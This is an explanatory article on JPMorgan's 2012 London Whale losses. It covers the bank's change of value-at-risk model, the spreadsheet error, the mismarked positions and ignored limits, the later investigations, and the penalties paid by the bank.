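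The CIO could properly plan for model changes, because the Basel 2.5 models were new and a first version may well overstate the risk of a hedged book. But it had put a figure on the benefit before the reviewers had finished their work. If they rejected a change or found that it raised the measured risk, the unit would miss its target and have to cut its positions to get the reduction.

Two events in January 2012 made closing positions even less attractive. Credit markets improved, so the SCP's protection lost value. On 19 January, the photography company Eastman Kodak filed for bankruptcy, which cost the SCP about $50 million. The CIO's managers wanted the book to gain from the next default, so they were reluctant to give up the protection it still held.

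The traders proposed to keep much of the short-risk position (protection bought) and add long-risk positions (protection sold) to offset it. Whether this lowers risk depends on how closely the two sides move together. Suppose a short-risk position has a daily standard deviation of $10 million, and the bank adds a long-risk position of the same size:

| Correlation between the two markets | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
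|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $10 million | $4.5 million |
| 0.5 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 0.2 | $10 million | $12.6 million |

In every row the bank holds twice as many contracts as before, and it will eventually have to close them all. The CIO adopted this strategy at the end of January, while it was changing the model that measured the risk.

### How JPMorgan calculated value-at-risk

JPMorgan used a one-day VaR at the 95% level for its internal risk limits and published it in its quarterly reports. To calculate it, the bank worked out what its current positions would have gained or lost from the market price moves on each of the previous 264 trading days. It then averaged the 33 worst results.

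This looks like a different measure from the one in the name. Thirty-three days out of 264 is one in eight, so the calculation is the expected shortfall over the worst 12.5% of days. A literal 95% VaR would be roughly the thirteenth or fourteenth worst result. The two are almost the same if results follow a normal distribution. The average of the worst share p of outcomes is then

σ × φ(z) / p

where σ is the standard deviation, z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the worst share p, and φ is the height of the normal curve at that point. For p = 0.125, z is 1.15 and φ(z) is 0.206, so the average is 1.647σ. The 95% quantile is 1.645σ.

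Averaging makes the figure steadier, because it depends on 33 days rather than one or two. It also takes some account of how bad the worst days are. For the position described earlier, which usually earns $3 million a day but occasionally loses $500 million, one such loss among the 264 days would give a VaR of $12 million, whereas a quantile would show no loss. The method slightly overestimates the 95% quantile for distributions with moderately fat tails. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal, the figure is about 4% too high.

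The bank's formula was therefore reasonable, but in January 2012 there was a problem with the 264 daily results that went into it. To produce these results for index tranches, a model has to convert past price movements into movements in default risk and correlation, apply those to current positions, and calculate what each contract would be worth.

Many retellings confuse this VaR with the models behind the bank's required capital. The measures differ in purpose and scale:

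| | VaR for limits and quarterly reports | VaR for capital under the 1996 rules | Comprehensive risk measure under Basel 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | One day | Ten trading days | One year |
| Confidence level | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Direct effect of a lower figure | More room under a risk limit | Less required capital | Less required capital |

With normally distributed results, a one-day VaR of $132 million at 95% corresponds to a ten-day VaR of about $590 million at 99%. The task force called the new model the "Basel II.5 model", which adds to the confusion between the two measures. The CIO wanted lower RWA, and its December plan relied on model changes to get it, but the figure that halved on 30 January was the 95% VaR. That fall gave the CIO room under its limit, though it doesn't show that JPMorgan's required capital fell by any particular amount.

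### From the breach to the new model, 16 to 30 January 2012

On Monday 16 January the CIO's VaR exceeded the unit's own limit of $95 million and pushed JPMorgan's total above the bank-wide limit of $125 million. The case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* reports that the breach lasted four days in a row, which takes it to Thursday 19 January, the day Kodak filed for bankruptcy.

One unit could do this to a bank with over $2 trillion of assets because a bank's VaR is not simply the sum of its units' VaRs. If the units' results are uncorrelated, it is the square root of the sum of the squares of their VaRs. For example, if one unit had a VaR of $100 million and the rest of the bank had a VaR of $75 million, the bank's VaR would be $125 million. A new model that halved the unit's VaR would lower the total to about $90 million, which is a larger reduction than the bank would get by closing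 a third of all its other positions.

The breach triggered a notice to senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. According to the notice, the CIO was the main cause and had developed a better VaR model for synthetic credit, which should reduce the unit's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved raising the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month.

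A temporary increase in a risk limit can be sensible when a unit needs time to close positions in an orderly way, but the CIO expected to end the breach by changing how it measured risk. The managers knew this when they agreed to the higher limit, and they had a forecast of the result before the reviewers approved the new model.

On Monday 23 January, the trader who supervised the model's developer emailed the developer about the reviewers, urging the developer to "keep the pressure on our friends" in model validation and quantitative research. *How JPMorgan lost over $4B* (2013), an investor's blog post, reproduces the task force's account of this email. Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager in the CIO, and a colleague in market risk also regularly asked the reviewers about their progress in the last two weeks of January.

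The CIO's VaR kept rising while it waited for approval of the new model, and by Friday 27 January it was $132 million, 39% above the CIO's own limit. The Model Review Group, the bank's internal team for validating models, approved the new model on Monday 30 January. The CIO's reported VaR dropped to $66 million, a fall too large to be explained by selling positions over one weekend.

### The limit that stayed at $95 million

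After the change, the CIO was $29 million below its VaR limit. If the ratio between the two models stayed the same, it could increase its positions by 44% before reaching the limit again. At that point, VaR under the old model would have been $190 million, twice the limit the unit had just breached and well above the limit for the whole bank.

JPMorgan would have had to lower the CIO's limit to $47.5 million to allow only the same positions as before, but it left the limit at $95 million. Under the 1996 Basel rules on capital models, banks were supposed to keep the link between their models and their trading limits consistent over time, because a limit means little if the risk measure it applies to changes.

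When a new model halves a risk figure and nobody has yet tested it against many actual results, the cautious choice is to lower the limit in proportion and raise it again as evidence comes in. With the limit halved to $47.5 million, the CIO would still have been in breach at $66 million, so its traders would have had to reduce their positions or ask openly for a higher limit. There is a case for keeping the limit at $95 million, but only if the new model is right. If management had decided it could accept a loss of $95 million on a bad day, and the old model had been reporting twice the true risk, the limit would have stopped the traders at half the risk management was willing to take. A more accurate model would correct this.

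### Who built, ran and reviewed the model

The developer was a quantitative analyst in the CIO who had never built a VaR model. According to the task force, the analyst asked for more support and didn't get enough. The analyst reported to the trader who had asked for the new model and whose positions the VaR limit constrained. A junior employee who reported to the analyst entered the data and ran the calculation each day.

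This arrangement did not require anyone to falsify a number, but the junior employee could report a mistake only to the model's designer, whose manager stood to gain from a low figure. The Model Review Group was the main safeguard because it sat outside the CIO and had no trading positions to defend. It gave the bank the formal independence that the Federal Reserve and OCC had called for in SR 11-7.

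The group's review was weak on the most important checks. It required only limited backtesting and did not properly compare the new model's figures with the old model's. The group reasoned that a more sophisticated model should be more accurate, so the comparison was unnecessary. This assumed what the review was supposed to test. A sophisticated model has more steps, and an error in any of them can affect the result.

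Even a month of the side-by-side testing that SR 11-7 recommended could have revealed a problem. If the old VaR was accurate and results were normally distributed, a new VaR half as large would produce about four exceptions in 21 trading days, when a 95% VaR should produce about one. If the reviewers had rejected any model with four or more exceptions, they would have had about a two in three chance of rejecting the new model and only a 2% chance of rejecting an accurate one. Testing against a full year of past prices would have given much stronger evidence, provided that the bank had reliable prices and position records.

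The reviewers also knew about some of the operational problems. The calculation ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next. The Model Review Group approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would carry out action plans, including automating this process, but the CIO had not completed them when the losses grew in the spring. This work should not have waited, because the bank was already using the spreadsheets to decide whether the CIO was within its limit.

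The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had sped up their work because of pressure from the CIO. It added, in a passage quoted in *How JPMorgan lost over $4B*, that they "may have been more willing to overlook the operational flaws". This doesn't establish that the reviewers would have rejected the model if they had taken another month. Because the review omitted the comparison with the old model, it might have missed the main error however long it took.

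The manual process failed visibly on 10 April, when the SCP lost $400 million and a spreadsheet error kept the day's loss out of the VaR. In an average of the 33 worst days, adding a $400 million loss can raise the result by up to $12 million. Staff in JPMorgan's investment bank first noticed the omission, and the CIO corrected it promptly. The people involved thought it was a one-off mistake, so they did not look for others.

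### The spreadsheet error

The most serious known error was in how the model measured daily changes. For each past day, the model had to calculate the relative change in the hazard rate, the yearly rate of default that a credit spread implies. For example, if investors expect to lose 60% of a bond's value in a default, a spread of 150 basis points implies a hazard rate of about 2.5% a year. The model did a similar calculation for correlations.

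The developer meant to divide the change in each rate by the average of the old and new values. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the two calculations are:

- intended: (110 − 100) / 105 = 9.5%
- in the spreadsheet: (110 − 100) / 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so this formula halved every change. Suppose the bank has sold protection on $10 billion of five-year debt at a spread of 100 basis points, and loses $5 million for each basis point the spread rises. A past day with this movement should enter the VaR calculation as a loss of about $48 million, but with the error it enters as a loss of about $24 million.

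*How JPMorgan lost over $4B* reproduces another passage in which the task force judged that this mistake had probably halved the measured volatility and so reduced the VaR. The task force could not tell how much the error had lowered the VaR, whether it affected every instrument, or when it had entered the spreadsheet. It also thought that changes in correlation would have offset some of the effect. Its findings therefore do not show that the error caused the whole fall in the reported VaR, which had also halved, from $132 million to $66 million.

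Uncertainty about which instruments the error affected matters a great deal in a hedged book. Take a long-risk and a short-risk position, each with a daily standard deviation of $10 million, in markets with a correlation of 0.9:

| Which movements the error halves | Reported 95% VaR |
|---|---|
| Neither side | $7.4 million |
| Both sides | $3.7 million |
| One side only | $9.7 million |

The error halves the VaR if it halves both sides of a hedge, but raises the VaR if it halves only one, because the hedge then seems less effective. It could therefore have affected different parts of the SCP quite differently.

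The date of the error also matters. If the formula was already wrong on 30 January, the error could have contributed to the fall that day, and the reviewers could have found it. If someone introduced the error later, while copying or revising a spreadsheet, it can't explain the initial fall, and the reviewers would not have seen it. The failure would then be a lack of control over changes to the model.

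### Repeated prices and unapproved software

The model's data also understated the volatility of less-traded tranches, because it often showed the same price for several days when a tranche did not trade. The task force found that staff had made some effort to estimate the missing price movements from similar, more actively traded products, but that the effort was "not organized or consistent".

How much repeated prices lower VaR depends on how long they stay unchanged. Take a single position with a true daily standard deviation of $10 million. If its price updates every day, the bank's method should give a VaR of about $16.5 million. If the price updates every fifth day and then catches up in one jump, most days in the window show no movement, and the average of the 33 worst results falls to about $14.3 million. If it updates only every 22 days, the window contains twelve price changes,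 about six of them losses, and the VaR is about $6.8 million. In a hedged book, repeated prices can also raise VaR, because the hedge's price moves on days when the tranche's recorded price does not.

The model also used software that its developer had written to price the tranches. In May 2012, while a member of the Model Review Group was examining the model, it emerged that this software had been using a different pricing method from the one the group had approved. The task force judged that this had little effect on the VaR, but the discovery led the bank to look more closely at the rest of the calculation, and JPMorgan then stopped using the model. The error in the formula was discovered only after that decision.

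None of this shows how much of the $66 million fall came from errors and how much from genuine improvement. To find out, JPMorgan would have to run a corrected version of the new model on the positions of 30 January. If the result were $100 million, the new model's design would account for $32 million of the fall and the errors for $34 million. If it were $132 million or more, the errors would account for all of it. The CIO's forecast of a 44% reduction doesn't help, because it came from the new model and may have included the same errors.

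### The case that the old model overstated risk

JPMorgan said it changed the model because the old one was too conservative. The trader who asked for the new model, its developer and the CIO's market-risk staff all took this view, and they may have been sincere. The SCP combined positions that were meant to offset each other, and a simple model can miss part of such an offset. In the earlier example, a model that uses a correlation of 0.5 where the true figure is 0.9 gives more than twice the correct VaR.

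A VaR that is too high can also do harm. A bank may close a useful hedge, or its managers may ignore limits because they no longer believe the figures. If banks could only adopt models that raise their measured risk, they could not correct an old model that overstated it.

But JPMorgan could have checked the claim against its daily results. If the old model reported double the true VaR and results were normally distributed, losses would exceed the reported figure on only about one day in 2,000, or once in eight years. If the model was accurate, they would exceed it on about thirteen days a year. Real results don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the two rates are so far apart that a year of daily results should have been informative. The Model Review Group should have asked the people who thought the old model was too conservative for this evidence before accepting a figure half as large.

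The errors weaken the bank's case for the new model but do not refute it, because a model can contain a serious mistake and still improve on the old one in other respects. JPMorgan's return to the old model in May 2012 does not prove that the old model was accurate either, since the bank needed a working alternative at short notice. According to a news report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*, the formula that the bank adopted for its credit derivatives in early 2013 was at least the fourth since January 2012. JPMorgan said that it made this change to be consistent with how it treated similar products elsewhere in the bank, and that the effect on its investment bank's average VaR was insignificant.

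## Other warnings, the losses and their disclosure, February to September 2012

The Chief Investment Office (CIO) had room to add positions because its reported VaR had fallen to $66 million while its limit was still $95 million. In February and March 2012 its traders sold a very large amount of credit protection, much of it on an index of big American companies with sound credit ratings. The net notional value of the Synthetic Credit Portfolio (SCP) rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. The portfolio began the year short risk and ended the quarter long risk, so a recession would now have cost JPMorgan money both on its loans and on the portfolio that was supposed to hedge them.

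The trading was partly self-reinforcing. The CIO was large enough to push spreads down by selling protection, so each round of sales supported the value of the protection it had already sold, but left it with a bigger position to close later. At the end of January Bruno Iksil, the trader the press later nicknamed the London Whale, told a supervisor that the size of the positions was becoming "scary". Hedge funds noticed that protection on the index had become cheap compared with protection on the companies in it, so they bought index protection from the CIO and waited for the price to recover. On 23 March Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, ordered the traders to stop.

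### Value-at-risk under the two models

The new VaR model gave almost no sign of this growth. The Senate Subcommittee's report allows a comparison with the old model at two points:

| CIO's one-day VaR at 95% | Late January | 6 April |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $132 million | $192 million |
| New model | $66 million | $68 million |
| New figure as a share of the old | 50% | 35% |

On 6 April, the CIO was $27 million below its limit under the new model, but it would have been at twice the limit under the old one.

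If the new model's figure had stayed at half the old model's, the CIO would have reached its limit again at about this point. It didn't, because the gap between the models widened. The most likely explanation is that the traders added positions that the two models treated very differently, such as long and short positions that offset each other closely under the new model. People who work under a limit tend to find the trades that use the least of it, and they can do this without knowing that the model is wrong if they see that a certain kind of trade barely changes the figure. This explanation is an inference from two pairs of figures, and the traders had other reasons to sell protection, but when a limit is based on a faulty measure, positions generally drift towards the risks it misses.

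Even the old model's VaR rose by only 45%, while the portfolio roughly tripled over the quarter. Both models offset long positions against short ones and used a one-day holding period.

### The comprehensive risk measure

JPMorgan had another estimate that did rise with the portfolio. To prepare for the Basel 2.5 rules, it had started to calculate the comprehensive risk measure (CRM), which estimates the loss in a one-in-a-thousand year. The CRM for the SCP more than tripled in seven weeks, from $1.97 billion on 4 January to $6.3 billion on 22 February, while the CIO's reported VaR halved.

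Peter Weiland, the senior risk manager in the CIO who had pressed for approval of the VaR model, received the new figures at the start of March. He told a colleague that they looked "like garbage" because they were two or three times as high as the earlier ones. He wrote to the bank's modellers that a loss of $6 billion in a year was "very difficult for us to imagine", but JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on the portfolio that year.

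The modellers, who worked outside the CIO, replied that the CIO had added $33 billion of long-risk positions between January and February, which accounted for the whole increase. Anyone with access to the bank's trading records could have quickly checked whether they were right.

Adding $33 billion of positions could triple the risk of a portfolio that already held more than that, because the risk of a hedged book depends on the difference between its two sides. For example, a book that is short risk on $30 billion and long risk on $25 billion of contracts that move in step has a net exposure of $5 billion. If the traders add $33 billion of long risk, the book holds 60% more contracts, but its net exposure becomes $28 billion in the other direction, more than five times as large.

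Weiland's reaction was understandable. The CRM model was new, the products had a short history, and a figure that triples in seven weeks is often a mistake. A careful risk manager should ask whether the model has broken. But the CIO applied this scepticism very unevenly. Its staff assumed that the new model was at fault when the CRM tripled in March, although they had urged the reviewers to hurry in January, when a new model halved the VaR.

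The close match between the $6.3 billion estimate and the eventual loss is weak evidence that the CRM was accurate. The estimate covered the positions held on 22 February, and the CIO kept adding to them for another month. Under the model, a loss that large should occur once in a thousand years, so its occurrence within ten months suggests, if anything, that the estimate was too low. Much of the final loss also arose because other traders knew JPMorgan would have to close its positions, which is hard to model. The CRM was useful because it was of the right order of magnitude and rising fast while the CIO could still have stopped adding to them.

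No limit applied to the CRM, so the increase didn't require anyone to cut positions or ask permission to keep them. CIO staff treated the CRM mainly as a forecast of required capital. Its rise from $1.97 billion to $6.3 billion was equivalent to a rise in risk-weighted assets (RWA) from about $25 billion to about $79 billion. In December the CIO had set out to cut its RWA by $13 billion, but it was now heading for an increase four times that size once the new rules took effect.

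### "Win on the methodology"

The CIO could bring the figure down by closing positions, but its traders had already found that this was expensive. They hoped instead to "win on the methodology", a phrase from the emails that the Senate Subcommittee published, by persuading the bank's modellers to calculate the CRM in a way that gave a lower result.

Arguing about method is a normal part of developing a model, and traders often know things about a product that the modellers don't. But the idea of winning makes the phrase revealing. The CIO already knew which answer it wanted and was looking for the method that would produce it. If the traders had been trying to learn how much the portfolio could lose, finding that the higher figure was right would have been just as useful to them.

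A second idea was to divide trades between two capital charges so as to make the total charge as low as possible. Under Basel 2.5, index tranches and their hedges went into the CRM and ordinary credit positions into the incremental risk charge, but some index positions could plausibly go in either. The analyst who had built the new VaR model proposed the division on 21 March, in an email to colleagues about optimising regulatory capital.

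The saving can be large because a bank calculates each charge separately and then adds them up. Suppose a group of tranches has an estimated worst-year loss of $500 million and an index position has one of $300 million. If the bank puts the index position with the tranches and the model treats it as a partial hedge, the combined loss might be $300 million. If the bank puts it in the other group, the total is $800 million. The lower figure is right for a genuine hedge, and the rules allowed it. The objection is to a bank deciding afterwards, trade by trade, to call a position a hedge or a separate investment depending on which gives the lower charge. The bank's holdings are the same either way.

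In a recorded call, CIO risk staff, whose job was to keep the CIO's risk figures honest, advised the analyst to be more careful about what to put in emails on this subject. The exchange suggests that they understood how the proposal would look to a supervisor. It doesn't prove that JPMorgan ever reported capital on this basis, and the Basel 2.5 rules were not yet in force in the United States.

### Limits on credit spreads and losses

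The CIO also had limits that depended much less on complicated models. One capped how much the portfolio would gain or lose if every credit spread rose by one basis point. The CIO exceeded this limit by 100% in January, by 270% in early February and by more than 1,000% in mid-April, when its exposure was more than eleven times the permitted amount. If the limit were $5 million, for example, the CIO would lose more than $55 million when spreads rose by one basis point, and they often move by several in a day.

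CIO risk managers considered this limit outdated, and they had a real argument. A rise of one basis point means little for a risky company whose spread is 600, and rather more for a safe one whose spread is 100. Return to the hedge described earlier, in which a trader buys protection on $1 billion of risky debt and sells it on $6 billion of safer debt. With five-year contracts, and leaving out discounting, the two ways of measuring its exposure give very different answers:

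| If spreads rise | Gain on protection bought | Loss on protection sold | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By one basis point everywhere | $0.5 million | $3 million | loss of $2.5 million |
| By 10% everywhere | $30 million | $30 million | zero |

The first measure shows a large unhedged position, and the second shows a perfect hedge. Which is more accurate depends on how the two markets move. If spreads fall on risky companies and rise on safe ones, as happened to JPMorgan in 2012, both sides of the position lose money.

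The CIO also had a limit on the 10% measure, and by the spring it had exceeded that too. Even if it had not, its answer to the first breach would have been inadequate, because a bank should replace a limit that no longer suits a portfolio or cut the positions. The CIO did neither for months, and its own risk managers disregarded the limit while the exposure rose from twice the permitted amount to eleven times.

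Stress tests and stop-loss advisories gave further warnings in March. A stress test estimates what a portfolio would lose in a particular bad scenario, such as a repeat of the 2008 crisis. A stop-loss advisory alerts managers when losses over a day, week or month pass a set amount. The Senate Subcommittee reported more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and advisories in the first four months of 2012, nearly half of them in April, compared with six in the second half of 2011. The total overstates the number of separate problems because a limit that stays breached can be counted again every day. Still, managers who received these notices got several on a typical working day.

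Stop-loss figures need no forecast, only an honest record of profits and losses. They can also expose a bad VaR model sooner than a backtest. The traders reported a loss of $550 million in March. If the CIO's VaR was about $67 million, its results had a daily standard deviation of about $41 million, or $191 million over the month's 22 trading days. If daily results were normally distributed and independent, a loss of $550 million or more would occur in about one month in 500. With a VaR of $190 million, close to the old model's figure in early April, it would occur in about one month in six. So the monthly loss was strong evidence against the new model, even if no single day's loss had exceeded the VaR. Independence is a doubtful assumption here, because a large position that other traders are betting against can lose money day after day. But the new VaR was too low for such a position whether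 or not the results were independent.

### How the traders valued the positions

These loss figures were too low. The CIO held derivatives that trade between dealers, so they had no single closing price. Dealers quote one price to buy and another to sell, and a bank values its position somewhere in between. Until January 2012 the CIO usually used the midpoint. In late January its traders began choosing values closer to the favourable end of the range.

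A small change in the spread used to value a large position can greatly change the reported loss. Suppose a bank has sold protection on $10 billion of five-year debt, and dealers quote spreads between 100 and 104 basis points. If the bank values its position at 100 instead of the midpoint of 102, its reported loss shrinks by up to $10 million. The bank could defend using 100 if that was the best estimate of what the position would fetch, but it can't honestly move from the midpoint to the edge of the range just to avoid showing a loss.

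For several days in March, a junior trader kept a spreadsheet of the difference between the reported values and the midpoints. By 16 March the difference had reached $432 million. Iksil said in a recorded call that day the situation was "getting idiotic". JPMorgan's finance staff later calculated that using midpoint prices would have added $512 million to the losses at the end of March.

The CIO had a small valuation control group that checked the traders' prices each month, but it accepted values within a tolerance around the market quotes, so it allowed most of the shift. Such a check can catch a single price far from the market quotes, but is much weaker when traders move nearly all their prices a little in the same direction.

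The firms on the other side of the trades provided a better check, because parties to a derivative usually exchange collateral according to its current value and so notice when they disagree about it. By late April, JPMorgan's disputes with its counterparties over the CIO's positions had reached $690 million. JPMorgan's investment bank held some of the same contracts and valued them differently. In May, JPMorgan told the CIO to use the investment bank's prices.

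Mismarking also weakened the other controls. If traders record a $90 million loss as $50 million, it does not count as an exception to a VaR of $67 million, and a backtest makes the model look better than it is. Understating losses delays a stop-loss advisory too. The traders supplied the loss figures for the backtest, and an analyst who reported to their supervisor had built the VaR model it tested.

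### April: the press reports and the earnings announcement

Investors first learned of the trades from the press. Treasury & Risk's *JP Morgan misled regulator investors* (2013) dates Bloomberg's first article to 5 April, while the Senate report dates it to 6 April, when the *Wall Street Journal* also covered the story. Bloomberg described an illiquid book so large that it was distorting credit indices. In later stories cited in the Senate report, Bloomberg wrote that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, had turned a conservative investment operation into a high-risk source of trading profits.

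JPMorgan's chief spokesperson told reporters on 10 April that the trades were hedges. The SCP lost about $400 million that day. That evening the CIO first sent managers an estimated loss of $6 million, then corrected it about ninety minutes later, after an argument among its staff. The actual loss was almost six times the VaR of $68 million. It was also twice the old model's figure, so that figure would have been too low as well.

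On 13 April the bank announced its first-quarter results. Douglas Braunstein, the chief financial officer, told analysts that JPMorgan was "very comfortable" with its positions, and Dimon dismissed the press coverage as a "complete tempest in a teapot". Neither man mentioned on the call that the SCP's reported losses for the quarter, together with the loss of 10 April, came to about $1.1 billion.

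In the accompanying filing, JPMorgan reported the CIO's average VaR for the quarter as $67 million. It did not disclose that the CIO had changed the model in January, although senior managers had known of the change in advance. Four weeks later, in its full quarterly report, JPMorgan restated the average as $129 million.

US securities rules require companies to explain material changes to a published VaR model in their annual and quarterly reports. JPMorgan could point out that the April filing was an earnings announcement, and that it had gone back to the old model by the time its full quarterly report was due. That may satisfy the rules. But for four weeks, while the press was asking how much risk the CIO had taken, the bank's only published figure was about half of what its previous method would have shown. A single sentence disclosing the change would have let investors discount the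 figure. It would also have given them reason to ask why a unit in the news for the size of its positions had recently changed how it measured their risk.

### The growth of the loss

Dimon disclosed the losses on 10 May, in a call the bank arranged at short notice. The SCP had lost about $2 billion since the end of March, and Dimon blamed errors, sloppiness and bad judgment. In its quarterly report that day, JPMorgan said the portfolio was "riskier, more volatile and less effective as an economic hedge" than it had believed. The bank's shares fell about 9% the next day, which took some $14 billion off its market value.

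The total kept rising because JPMorgan still held most of the positions, and the whole market now knew it:

| Date | Loss on the SCP |
|---|---|
| End of January | $100 million for the month |
| End of February | $169 million since the start of the year |
| End of March | $719 million, later restated as about $1.4 billion |
| 10 May | About $2 billion more since the end of March |
| 13 July | $5.8 billion for the first half of the year |
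| End of September | At least $6.2 billion |

On 13 July JPMorgan restated its first-quarter results, adding $660 million to the quarter's losses. In May its finance staff had reviewed the traders' prices and accepted them as consistent with industry practice. The bank changed its mind after listening to recorded calls that raised doubts about whether the traders had given their honest estimates. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a presentation published the same day as the restatement, called the CIO's judgment, execution and escalation in the first quarter "poor" and said that scrutiny of the unit had not kept up with its activities.

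In early July JPMorgan moved most of the SCP to its investment bank, which had more experience with these products. The CIO kept about $12 billion of index positions and closed them during the third quarter, losing about $450 million more. Treasury & Risk puts the loss at more than $6.2 billion over nine months. JPMorgan still earned $21.3 billion in 2012, and the loss never threatened its depositors, though a smaller bank with the same position might not have survived.

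### The old model returns, and a third replaces it

On the 10 May call, Dimon told analysts that the bank now considered the January model inadequate and had gone back to the one it had used for several years. When an analyst asked why JPMorgan had changed the model, Dimon replied that the bank constantly updated its models to try to improve them. Banks do generally update their models, but his answer left out that the CIO had been over its limit when JPMorgan changed this one.

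In the third quarter of 2012 JPMorgan replaced the old model with a third one for the synthetic credit positions, most of which by then belonged to the investment bank. The third model cut the whole bank's VaR by about 20%.

The reduction for the credit positions alone was probably larger. In the earlier example, where a unit has a VaR of $100 million and the bank has a VaR of $125 million, the unit's VaR would have to fall by about a third to cut the bank's by 20%.

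A second large reduction within a year was bound to look suspicious, but its size alone doesn't show whether it was correct. The old model may have overstated the risk of hedged positions all along, as the CIO had argued in January. Unlike in January, JPMorgan told investors about the change and its effect in the quarterly report for the period when the change was made.

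## What the investigations found and how far the model change explains the losses

JPMorgan, a Senate subcommittee, several regulators and a watchdog inside the Federal Reserve investigated the losses, and they agree on most of what happened. They disagree about whether the Chief Investment Office (CIO) was careless or was trying to make its risk look smaller, and about how senior the people to blame were.

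### The bank's account and the Senate's

JPMorgan's task force held the traders mainly responsible because they had designed a bad strategy and then understated its losses. It also criticised the managers above them and counted the approval and operation of the new value-at-risk (VaR) model among the bank's control failures. By its account, the bank sincerely intended the new model as an improvement but botched it.

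The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations saw the model change as part of a pattern. It found that when the CIO broke its limits, JPMorgan let the breaches continue, raised the limits or changed how it measured risk to get lower results. It also concluded that the bank kept information from its regulator and misled investors.

The two accounts also differ on what the portfolio was for. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2012 that it had "morphed" into something that created new risks rather than protecting the bank, which implies it began as a hedge. But an exhibit from the Senate Subcommittee's hearing shows that JPMorgan's own auditors had described the CIO's credit trades as "proprietary position strategies", meaning bets with the bank's money. If the portfolio was a sound hedge that went wrong in early 2012, the fault lies mostly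 with the people who ran it that winter, but if it was a bet from the start, senior managers had for years let a trading operation run without the controls they applied to their investment bank.

Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, worked directly for Dimon. The task force's view of Dimon's responsibility was "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". Gandel (2013) pointed out in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review* that much of the blame fell on junior staff or on executives who had already left. Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told Gandel that a company runs a review this way only if it doesn't want to find anything too damaging. Members of JPMorgan's board reviewed the board's own conduct and found little wrong with it.

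Simon Lorne, a former general counsel of the SEC, thought the bank had done the right thing. Regulators were investigating anyway, and the bank had halved Dimon's pay to $11.5 million as a result of the review. Outside reviews also had a poor record. Critics called the external reviews of mortgage foreclosures at JPMorgan and other banks expensive and flawed, and the banks had just shut them down.

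Both sides have a point. People outside JPMorgan know about the faulty spreadsheet formula only because the task force described it in its appendix, and an outside lawyer might never have found it. But the task force's leader reported to the chief executive, so he was poorly placed to judge how much the chief executive was to blame.

### What the supervisors had in hand

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, was the main supervisor of JPMorgan's national bank. In January 2012 it received emails from the bank about the CIO's model change and asked no questions about it. The Senate Subcommittee also found that the OCC failed to notice when, early in 2012, the CIO's regular monthly reports stopped arriving.

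The CIO had a useful comparison of the two models for the same positions on the same day. In an email published by the Senate Subcommittee, an employee estimated that the new method would put the CIO's VaR for 26 January at about $76 million, instead of the more than $115 million it was reporting. A reduction of at least a third in the VaR of a unit that was over its limit should have led someone to ask why the models differed.

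The OCC expressed its scepticism later, in May, when the losses were public and its staff mocked the CIO's "make believe voodoo magic" hedge in internal emails. In November 2012 the OCC told JPMorgan that its management of VaR models was unsafe and unsound, a legal finding that lets American supervisors force a bank to change its practices. The finding concerned how the bank approved and ran its models, which the OCC could have examined in January without knowing about the later losses.

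The Federal Reserve supervised JPMorgan's parent company, mostly through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014) traces how the New York Fed had repeatedly come close to looking at the CIO:

| Year | Proposed examination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | The CIO's trading for the bank's own account | Not done |
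| 2009 | A full examination, recommended by another Federal Reserve team | Not done |
| 2010 | The CIO's governance, appetite for risk and risk management | Not done |

The New York Fed had too few examiners and more urgent work, and it tracked its planned work poorly. When it reorganised its JPMorgan team in 2011, it lost much of what its staff knew about the CIO. It also never discussed its concerns with the OCC, which might have done the planned work instead. The two agencies did not agree on who examined what. JPMorgan had booked the losing trades in a type of subsidiary for international business that the Federal Reserve was supposed to examine every year, but the traders worked for a branch of the national bank, which the OCC supervised.

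The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General said it could not predict whether any of these examinations would have found the weaknesses behind the losses. This is fair, because examiners in 2010 could have found that nobody had written down the portfolio's purpose, but the spreadsheets behind the new VaR model did not yet exist. The low priority was also easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. JPMorgan had about $150 billion of core capital at the end of 2011, and a $6.2 billion loss was about 4% of that. An examiner who ranked units by how much they could threaten the bank's survival would have had reason to start elsewhere.

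### Penalties and prosecutions

On 19 September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to four regulators. The OCC received $300 million, according to IR Impact's *Whale trading loss* (2013). The SEC and the Federal Reserve received $200 million each, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority about $220 million. The total was roughly 4% of the bank's 2012 profit.

The bank also admitted wrongdoing, which companies settling with the SEC rarely did. The Los Angeles Times' *JPMorgan admits it broke securities laws in ‘London Whale’ case* (2013) reported that observers saw this as a first for a major American bank since the financial crisis. The SEC charged JPMorgan with misstating its results and lacking the controls to stop its traders from overvaluing their positions (*JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing*, 2013).

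The provisions the SEC relied on, as listed by NYU Law, require a company to file accurate reports, keep accurate books and maintain adequate controls. A company can break all of them without meaning to deceive anyone, so the bank's admission is good evidence that its controls failed but weak evidence about anyone's intentions. IR Impact went further than these provisions when it wrote that the bank had "intentionally misstated" its results.

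A month later JPMorgan paid another $100 million, this time over the trading itself, to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. The CIO had sold more than $7 billion of protection on one index on 29 February 2012, and the CFTC called this reckless use of a manipulative device. The bank admitted some of the CFTC's findings and neither admitted nor denied the rest.

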